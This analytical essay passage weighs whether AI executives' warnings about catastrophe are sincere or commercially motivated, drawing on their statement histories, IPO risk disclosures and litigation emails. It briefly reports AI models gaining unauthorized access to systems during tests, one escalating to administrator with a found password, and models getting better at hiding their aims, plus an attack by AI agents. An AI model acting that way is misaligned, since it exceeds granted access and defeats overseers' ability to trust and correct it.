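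AI also changes while people change jobs, so a leader who grows more alarmed may simply have seen better models. Comparing the leader with someone whose job stayed the same helps to allow for this. Suppose a chief executive and a professor both put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, and two years later the professor says 25 percent and the executive says 5. If the professor's change reflects what both of them learned about AI, the executive should also have reached 25 percent, and something else must explain the 20-point gap. Leaders seldom give figures this regularly, but they usually say enough to show whether they became more or less worried.

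### Musk and Altman

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he told an audience at MIT that he was inclined to favor some regulatory oversight. He had put money into DeepMind but had no AI company of his own, and a few months later he gave $10 million to safety research. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in February 2018, and compared AI with nuclear weapons again the next month. He still calls the danger "very significant" now that he sells AI himself, as Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

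Musk changed his account of the danger more than his level of alarm. In December 2022, three months before he registered X.AI, he wrote that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with training it to lie, was deadly. When he launched the company in July 2023, he argued that an AI built to be as curious and truthful as possible would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He was thus presenting his own product as part of the remedy for a danger that included other companies' chatbots.

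In a February 2015 post, written while he was running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to monitor progress, require safeguards above a certain level of capability, and fund groups that complied. He thanked Amodei, among others, for reading drafts, so the two men's early statements are not independent. Altman co-founded OpenAI that December.

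Altman became less alarmed between 2023 and 2025, going from asking senators to require licenses to warning them against requiring government approval. AI kept improving during those years, and Hinton, who watched the same progress from outside the industry, was still giving his estimate of 10 to 20 percent in December 2024. Altman's September 2024 essay, which named disruption to jobs as the only risk, came out nine days before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. He may also have been reassured that hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. But his company's needs explain why he became less alarmed better than any advance in AI does. His renewed alarm in September 2026 is different because it followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

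### Amodei

Alexander traces Amodei's concern back to October 27, 2013, when Amodei took part in a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time and had no apparent commercial motive.

By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared that companies would neglect safety in a race to build powerful AI, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled in a New Yorker article, which Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more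 money and win.

Nine years later, in his September 2026 essay, Amodei again asked the laboratories to coordinate. In between, he founded Anthropic, campaigned for export controls and said that the last thing he wanted was to slow down. He gave coordination less prominence while his company was catching up and returned to it once the company was ahead. We would expect this if Anthropic's interests influenced him. However, a small company has little power to make its rivals cooperate, and Amodei says the models of those years were too weak for a pause to be useful.

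Amodei now names more harms than he did in 2017, when he talked mostly about accidents and races. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also covers biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, points out that Amodei had raised all of these before, but now used starker language and sometimes expected the harm sooner. Kahn considers the essay a sincere warning but also a marketing message, because Amodei repeatedly credits Claude's "constitution" with reducing the risks, and that document sets Anthropic's models apart from its competitors'.

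One passage is harder to read as marketing because it doesn't make Claude more appealing to customers and gives lawmakers a reason to investigate Anthropic. After discussing authoritarian governments, Amodei names AI companies as the next danger and says they could use their products to brainwash users (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). He admits this is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company.

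### DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. All three then worked for Google, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI arrived, he guessed maybe 5 percent, maybe 50. He signed the statement on extinction in 2023, after nine years at Google, so the sale does not seem to have changed his mind or silenced him.

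Hassabis was more reassuring in public at first. In February 2015 he told reporters that Musk was right that AI posed risks, but that any technology worth worrying about was decades away. This suited Google, though it was also a reasonable forecast when DeepMind's most famous system played Atari games. By 2023 he had signed the same statement as Legg and was comparing the risk from AI to climate change. Google owned DeepMind throughout, so progress in AI explains his growing alarm better than DeepMind's ownership does.

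Hassabis's position on military use seems to have changed with his job. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they got Google to agree not to use their technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind because the world had become more dangerous, but the new position also opened a market for his employer.

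Suleyman's record is the least consistent. In June 2015, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, he dismissed fears of superhuman machines acting on their own and called AI a tool that people control. In May 2023, while running Inflection AI, he signed the extinction statement. That September, while promoting a book on the need to contain AI and synthetic biology, he told MIT Technology Review that the debate about existential risk was "a completely bonkers distraction". He made both 2023 statements in the same job, less than four months apart, so neither a new employer nor a major advance in AI explains the difference.

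At Microsoft he has talked more about losing control of AI. In late 2025 he started a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence" and said that Microsoft would abandon any system that might escape human control. A new contract with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue human-level AI by itself. An advance in AI may have worried him, but he was also introducing a new lab that needed to stand out from its competitors.

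### LeCun

Yann LeCun's lack of alarm about AI has also outlasted a change of job. He led AI research at Meta for most of the period from 2013 to 2025, and in 2023 he called the fear that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the probability of doom at under 0.01 percent. This view suited Meta, which was giving away its models, but LeCun has since left to start his own company and still says he isn't worried.

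LeCun was as unworried about AI risk long before he had a company as he is now. Alexander mentions this lack of worry together with the fact that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, which invites readers to connect the two. But Alexander defends Amodei on the grounds that his views predate his company, and that defense works equally well for LeCun. LeCun's new company also follows from his beliefs. He thinks language models cannot reach human intelligence, and the company is developing an alternative that he set out in a 2022 paper while still at Meta.

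LeCun's reasons are mostly predictions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. As a guest in 2024, LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually and that people would have AI assistants to block hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Koçak and colleagues compared him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable. Across all the opposing arguments about existential risk, 26 percent of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts, 40 percent about what causes what, and only 11 percent about values.

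A leader's change of mind is hard to interpret. Someone who revises a forecast after seeing a new model may be responding to evidence. But forecasts are also easy to adjust to suit an employer, because nobody can check them until years later.

| Person | Level of alarm | Harm named | Remedy | What the changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | High throughout | Takeover; from 2022, also dishonest chatbots | Regulation; from 2023, also xAI's own models | The new harm and remedy came with the new company |
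| Altman | High in 2015, lower by 2024, higher in 2026 | Extinction, then lost jobs, then wider dangers again | Regulation, then a light touch, then outside checks | The company's growth, then an incident with its AI |
| Amodei | High throughout; most urgent in 2026 | Accidents and races, then many more | Cooperation, then export controls, then both | AI for the urgency; probably the job for some of the remedies |
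| Hassabis | Low in 2015, higher by 2023 | Loss of control and misuse | Limits on Google, then international coordination | AI for the alarm; perhaps the job for military use |
| Legg | High throughout | Extinction | Safety research | No clear change |
| Suleyman | Low in 2015, mixed in 2023, higher since | Misuse, then also loss of control | Containment | Unclear |
| LeCun | Low throughout | Control of AI by a few companies | Open research and better designs | No change |

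### People who gave something up

Most of the people in the table became richer or more powerful when they changed jobs. But Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon all left companies and kept warning about AI, and made some personal sacrifices to do so.

In 2015, while working part-time for Google, Hinton told a meeting in London that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. By the spring of 2023, while still at Google, he thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, and he attributed the change to how good the latest models were. He resigned that May. He was 75, so he probably gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have.

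Kokotajlo was publishing AI forecasts before he joined OpenAI. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI withdrew the threat to his shares after it became public, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

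Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before it listed its shares, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Two days later, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

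These people have less reason than an executive to exaggerate for a company's benefit, but they are not a fair sample of former employees. An engineer who leaves for a better salary has no reason to announce that AI seems safe, so we mostly hear from the worried. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused have the opposite effect by keeping some critics quiet.

People who stay can be almost as alarmed. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's call to slow down, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon wrote but stayed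 at Anthropic. Those who leave and those who stay seem to disagree more about whether working at such a company helps than about how dangerous AI is.

### Researchers outside the companies

In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, the mostly academic respondents gave high estimates of the risk, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This suggests that researchers with nothing to sell are no less worried than the companies, which would be surprising if the companies had invented the danger.

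In the 2023 edition of the same survey, which had 2,778 respondents, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Those in industry were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of about 13 percent to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 percent among academics. Company salaries therefore don't seem to make researchers either exaggerate or deny the danger. But "industry" includes many people who don't work for frontier developers, and hardly any chief executives.

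Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's 2023 edition. Only 15 percent of the researchers who were invited took part. If half of them put the risk at 5 percent or more and everyone who ignored the invitation thought it was zero, only 7.5 percent of those invited would put it at 5 percent or more. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and gives good reasons to reject such an extreme scenario. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 percent. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, and that many respondents may have had disasters other than extinction in mind.

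Knowledge may affect views on AI risk more than employment does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

Academics also have interests. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers at frontier companies described leaders who openly discussed the danger of AI that automates AI research. One academic participant described a fear of losing funding for raising the subject, and another said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If this is common, academics' public statements may understate their concern,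 and an anonymous survey is a better guide to what they think. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, a view close to that of the chief executives who called for a slower pace that autumn.

### What the early warnings rule out

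Alexander uses this history to argue that the leaders who warn about AI were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. Grace writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she has been close to the subject since at least 2009, before any of today's prominent AI companies existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the record on openparliament.ca.

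The early record is close to conclusive evidence that Amodei and Legg did not invent their fears to advertise a product, because they voiced them in 2008 and 2013, years before there was a product to advertise. The evidence is also strong for Musk, who spent money on the problem. It is weakest for Altman, whose first post came only ten months before he announced OpenAI and whose job was to help people start companies. Emails between Altman and Musk that later became public show that Altman was planning a laboratory soon after his posts.

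But their warnings changed somewhat. Musk added a danger that he blamed on rivals' chatbots. Altman said least about extinction while he was raising billions of dollars, and Amodei moved between cooperation and competition as Anthropic's position changed. A person can sincerely hold a belief for a decade and still talk about it more when that is useful, or choose whichever of several reasonable remedies suits his company. Krueger allowed for something similar when he told the committee that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he said they were mostly frightened of what they were about to build and wanted someone to defuse the race.

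So the early warnings are strong evidence against the claim that leaders made up their fears, but much weaker evidence against the claim that self-interest affects what they emphasize, when they speak and what they ask for. Critics often make the first claim when they have evidence only for the second.

### Worry as a reason to start a company

Another explanation is selection: leaders who sell models may warn about them because worried people are more likely to start such companies. In a hypothetical group of 20 AI founders, ten are worried about the technology and ten are not. Eight of the worried founders and two of the others start companies that build and sell models, promising to be careful, while the remaining ten start other kinds of AI companies. If only the worried founders warn about AI, eight of the ten who sell models will do so, compared with two of the other ten. The business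 model then predicts the warnings very well, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything for money.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence each gave researchers who distrusted the existing laboratories another place to work. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to control the most powerful AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic after disputes about safety and other matters. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

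This was also a deliberate strategy. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, writes that until about 2023 most people working on AI safety saw little hope of a global pause. They planned for worried companies to take the lead and use that lead for safety research at the last moment. He wants to keep this option open, and argues against the view that such companies should stop unilaterally and their worried employees should resign.

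Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race for power. In his view, both sides believe they are the good people and conclude that they must build dangerous AI before the bad people do. Buterin does not deny that the fear is sincere, but in his account, as in Cowen's, sincere fear and ambition lead to the same conduct.

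A leader's beliefs about risk can also shape the company's business model. Anthropic's founders wanted controllable models because they feared what might happen without that control. Kahn reports that their safety work also made Claude more reliable, which helped the company win large corporate customers. Its revenue now depends partly on a reputation for taking danger seriously, so Amodei has a commercial reason to keep saying what he already believed. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens a purely personal financial motive but doesn't reduce the company's need for customers or the founders' control of the company.

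Selection may affect both whether leaders see danger and how much they see. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone is unlikely to build it, and someone who sees no danger has no reason to found a lab devoted to safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives estimates of over 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, neither of whom runs a frontier developer. Amodei's and Musk's estimates are much lower, but still high enough to make careful development seem urgent and low enough to make it seem worth trying. The two men may have founded companies because they held such views, or running a company may have kept their estimates within a range that let them continue.

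People who gave early warnings also had something to gain, because worrying about AI could attract money and talented colleagues before they had a product. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had long worried about AI, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. The following month it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A shared fear of AI was also a way to meet future donors and employers, though nobody could have planned this in 2013. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in that year's discussion at MIRI alongside Amodei, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

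## What companies tell investors, courts and the public

A company can address several audiences within weeks, so AI changes less between its statements than it does over the years in which people change jobs. Amodei published his essay on slowing down on September 12, 2026, and Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors on October 26. Anthropic sold the same products to the same customers on both dates. If it described the danger differently to investors, the most likely reason is the change in audience.

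### What the law rewards

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of the investment in a section called the risk factors. If the company leaves out something important and the price falls, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Listed companies then report on their risks every year in a document called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) points out that false or incomplete 10-Ks can lead to fines, lawsuits or even criminal charges.

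Leaving out a warning can therefore cost a company much more than adding one. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares. Suppose there was one chance in 10,000 that a danger the company had not mentioned would halve the share price, and that investors would recover the whole loss in court. Leaving the danger out would cost about $4 million on average, while adding a paragraph would cost a few hours of a lawyer's fees. One more warning among hundreds probably wouldn't put off any investors.

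Interviews carry much less liability. Investors can sue over them too, but generally have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each in 2018 after he tweeted that he had secured funding to take the company private, a claim that people could check within weeks. A guess about the chance of human extinction, by contrast, is an opinion about the distant future, and it would be very hard to prove in court that the speaker didn't believe it.

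These incentives should make a company's prospectus sound more worried than its leaders. But they give the company little reason to warn about extinction, since no shareholders would be left to sue. The law mostly gives it reason to warn about smaller disasters and about how a frightening reputation could hurt its sales.

A company also has to keep its prospectus consistent with what its leaders have already said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the filing alongside Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. After its chief executive gave that figure, Anthropic would have looked dishonest if it had told investors nothing about catastrophe. The warning in the prospectus partly follows from his public statements, so we can't count it as separate evidence that he means them.

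### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

The length of Anthropic's risk factors is weak evidence that the company is unusually afraid. They take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times what Meta wrote when it went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not widely seen as a threat to humanity, wrote 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

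In its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", which could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence. Reporters often shortened it to a warning about Anthropic's own products, but it concerns advanced AI in general and applies only if safeguards are missing. Anthropic also attributes the concern to unnamed people and does not say whether the company shares it.

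Mills calls these the most extreme risk factors in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He objects that it used the passive voice whenever it mentioned existential risk and treated making AI do what people intend as a mostly ordinary problem. Both may be right, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz with what its own people say elsewhere.

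The table puts the prospectus under the same six headings as Amodei's September essay.

| Heading | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Loss of control | Misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, lost jobs and others |
| Severity | Large at first, then growing | Up to existential |
| Probability | No number; a worry about the next 6 to 12 months | No number and no date for the worst harms |
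| Product blamed | OpenAI's, then the whole industry's | Advanced AI in general for the worst harms; Anthropic's own models for particular incidents |
| Remedy | Outside evaluators, shared limits on pace, international coordination | Mainly Anthropic's own safeguards, which it admits are incomplete |
| Audience | Readers of his website, with rivals and governments in view | Investors, and courts if investors sue |

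Investors read about a worse outcome than Amodei's readers did, but Amodei gave a date, so anyone can check in 2027 whether a swarm of AI agents has taken over the internet. No check could ever disprove Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could be dangerous without safeguards.

Anthropic was much more specific about its own models. It told investors that four of them had gained access to other organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator, change settings and read someone's personal information. It also said its models were getting better at hiding their aims, so its measurements of how well they follow human intentions might become less reliable. Courts have given companies a reason to be frank about problems that have already occurred. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook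 for describing the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility when the company knew it had already happened.

Anthropic made a stronger claim about biological weapons to investors than Amodei had made to lawmakers. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. A little over three years later, Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. We would expect this if he gave the senators his honest forecast.

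What Anthropic told investors and lawmakers differed most on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus centers on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Weeks later, Amodei proposed his legal limits on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to everyone, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Still, a lawmaker who read only the essay would have a very different idea of Anthropic's goals from an investor who read only the prospectus.

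In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic lists harms only as possible costs to itself. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so his complaint is really about the law. That purpose also explains why Anthropic discusses the end of humanity in the same section as shortages of computing power and local opposition to data centers.

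Two of the risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing bear on the theory that warning about AI is a form of advertising. Anthropic says that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It also says that its views on safety could bring political backlash and harsher regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Lawyers list remote possibilities as well as likely ones, so these disclosures don't prove that Anthropic's public warnings about AI hurt the company more than they help it. But Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department had already shown that the political harm was real.

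If public warnings are now a legal liability, we would expect Amodei to become more guarded. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the listing to test Anthropic's promise to put safety before commercial success. By early December, the shares had traded for only about two weeks, which is too short a time to tell.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

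The risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus, filed on May 20, 2026, start on page 26, as they do in Anthropic's, and end 38 pages later. Anthropic's section is longer, but Musk's estimate of the chance of doom lies within Amodei's range, so how worried each leader is doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthropic's may be longer because the company depends on one technology whose legal position is unsettled, or because its founders care more about being seen to warn people.

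OpenAI would be the best comparison, since it also depends on selling models. It has confirmed filing confidentially for a listing (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but no prospectus seems to have become public by early December. For years OpenAI advised its private investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because it might be hard to know what role money would play once AI matched human abilities. That warning was about financial returns and assumed that the investors would survive the arrival of such AI.

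### Whether publicity rules kept leaders quiet

Companies often say little in public before they list, because US law restricts attempts to stir up demand for shares before investors can read a prospectus. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google listed, and the company had to add it to its prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on June 1 in a few sentences under Rule 135, which lets a company say that it plans to sell shares and little else.

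These rules did not stop Amodei from warning about AI. He published essays on AI policy in June, September and November, and took questions beside Trump at the White House in between. The September essay appeared 44 days before the prospectus, and another rule generally protects what a company says more than 30 days before filing if it doesn't mention the sale. The November essay appeared during the sale, so Anthropic's lawyers presumably did not consider a policy argument a sales pitch.

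The rules may still have influenced the tone. They make it risky for a leader to boast about growth or future products but do little to discourage him from describing a danger, so an executive who wants attention during these months can get it more safely with a warning. Altman became more alarmed while his company had a draft on file, which fits this explanation, though the attack on Hugging Face is a simpler one. SpaceX had already listed in June, so Musk had no such reason to prefer warnings, but he still supported Amodei's call.

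### What other companies tell their shareholders

Anthropic is one company with unusual founders. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues looked at companies more generally, searching more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The reports covered 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent to 43 percent, and nearly all of the growth came after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

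By 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description, while only 7 percent did the reverse. Many companies with no AI to sell were therefore warning about it. These warnings can't have been advertising, but a law that punishes omissions would explain them.

The researchers then read the AI warnings in 50 of the 2024 filings. Ten came from the largest American technology companies, 20 from companies chosen at random, and 20 from companies that had just started to list AI as a risk. Two people sorted 444 sentences by type of risk and agreed reasonably well. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, came up about twice as often as harms to society. Companies also warned of falling behind in AI. Many of the sentences were so general that they could have appeared in any company's filing.

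None of the 50 companies' filings mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, such as an ability to deceive people or help build weapons. The sample included Alphabet and Tesla, so Hassabis's signature on the extinction statement and Musk's decade of warnings had not led their companies to raise the subject with shareholders. It also included Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders dismiss such dangers.

This supports the idea that the audience shapes what companies say. It also makes Anthropic's prospectus look more unusual, because Anthropic faced the same law and still wrote about existential risk. However, the filings are almost two years older than the prospectus, and AI agents had done far more damage by late 2026. Companies also only have to report what could matter to investors, so their silence doesn't show that their leaders are unconcerned. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that companies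 understated the risks of climate change and cyberattacks until regulators demanded more. The threat of lawsuits evidently doesn't produce full disclosure when every company in an industry leaves out the same thing.

### Two hundred large companies

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of documents. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies as of December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900, then collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results for each company. They also asked 178 of the companies for corrections, and 16 replied.

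Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The number of risks the others acknowledged depended partly on what they did with AI. The table covers these 100 companies, and one company can appear in several rows.

| Role | Companies | Average number of risks, out of 24 | Most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops general-purpose AI | 13 | 8.1 | Discrimination (85%) |
| Provides chips, computing or data | 25 | 4.7 | Weapons and cyberattacks (52%) |
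| Develops specialized AI | 53 | 3.8 | Discrimination (49%) |
| Deploys AI in its work or products | 96 | 3.0 | Discrimination (43%) |

This is the best systematic evidence that a company's place in the AI business predicts how much it says about risk. The order also matches what leaders say in public, where people who build models talk about danger more than people who sell chips. But there are only 13 developers and they differ widely, so if we treat them as a sample, their true average could be anywhere from about 5 to 11. Developers also tend to publish more about AI, which gives them more chances to mention a risk. Industry explains part of the pattern too, because information companies that do not develop general-purpose AI still acknowledged 4.8 risks on average.

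Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the danger that divides their leaders. Misalignment means AI acting against the goals or values of the people who make or use it. Discrimination by AI has already led to lawsuits and regulations, so a company's lawyers know what it could cost. A company that admits its models might resist control has no established rule to comply with and may frighten its customers.

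Companies in general did not focus on the worst risks. In a companion study, 272 experts judged how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by these judgments and by how many companies acknowledged them, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rho was −0.16, with a margin of error from −0.54 to 0.28, so the experts' ratings did not predict which risks companies would acknowledge. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of a race to build AI or of power concentrating among those who control it, though the experts placed both among the five most severe risks.

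Nolan reports that Anthropic told its investors AI could "concentrate power and wealth". But the study didn't include Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew their sample. The 13 developers it covers include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, which earn most of their money from other businesses. The study therefore can't show whether companies that depend on selling models admit to more risks than other developers do. A repeat could include Anthropic, and OpenAI if it goes public.

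The study also counts documents, so anything Hassabis says about extinction affects Alphabet's total only if the company puts it in a report. A single sentence that a cautious lawyer added counts as much as a chapter that the chief executive wrote.

### Comparing private and public words

Filings and interviews are both meant for outsiders. To find out whether leaders believe what they say in them, we would want to compare it with what they tell each other. A well-known study of the oil company ExxonMobil shows how to do this.

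In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes examined 187 documents from 1977 to 2014. They found that 83 percent of the scientific papers by company researchers and 80 percent of the internal documents accepted that climate change is real and caused by people. Only 12 percent of the company's paid opinion pieces in The New York Times accepted this, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

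ExxonMobil's defenders objected that most of the early opinion pieces came from Mobil and most of the internal documents from Exxon, which were separate companies until 1999. The objection matters because two companies can hold different views without either deceiving anyone. Supran and Oreskes answered it in 2020 with a much larger collection of advertisements and concluded that each company had misled the public.

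The closest thing AI has to such an archive comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and both sides have since released private messages. The table compares some of these messages with what OpenAI's founders were saying in public.

| Subject | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (February 2015) | Altman tells Musk he has wondered whether anyone can stop humanity from developing AI, and thinks almost certainly not (May 2015) |
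| Rivals | OpenAI says the world needs a leading laboratory that puts a good outcome for all above its own interest (December 2015) | Altman says it would be good if someone other than Google built AI first (May 2015) |
| Openness | OpenAI says it will strongly encourage its researchers to publish (December 2015) | Sutskever writes that OpenAI should become less open as AI gets closer, and that sharing helps with recruitment for now (January 2016) |
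| Power | OpenAI promises not to help concentrate power unduly (April 2018) | Sutskever and Brockman warn Musk that his plan could give him "absolute control" of human-level AI (September 2017) |

The private messages are consistent with the public statements about the danger of AI. Nobody in them admits to faking the fear, and Musk told his colleagues in 2016 that the possibility of DeepMind winning was causing him extreme stress. The private and public statements differ most clearly on openness. OpenAI presented sharing its research as a principle, but three weeks later its chief scientist privately described it as partly a way to hire people, and Musk agreed. The founders also talked far more about beating Google in private than in public, which fits Cowen's view that each of these men fears the others' success.

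These messages are weaker evidence than ExxonMobil's internal documents. Lawyers chose them to win a case about promises and control, and had little reason to look for doubts about AI risk. Altman also had as much reason to sound worried in his private emails as on his blog, because he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money he wanted.

Brockman's private journal, parts of which also became evidence, avoids this problem because he was not trying to persuade anyone. In one entry from 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. This fits Page Hedley's recollection of Brockman's priorities that year. The entry does not show that Brockman thought AI was safe, since he could have wanted to be rich and still feared it.

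OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk in a deposition why he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He said it had seemed like a good idea and that he wanted people to make safety a priority, and he denied that his new AI company was the reason. Although lying under oath is a crime, the oath makes this answer little more reliable than an email, because no prosecutor could prove what his motive was. He also claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and his own chatbot had not, which is a risk statement aimed at a rival's product.

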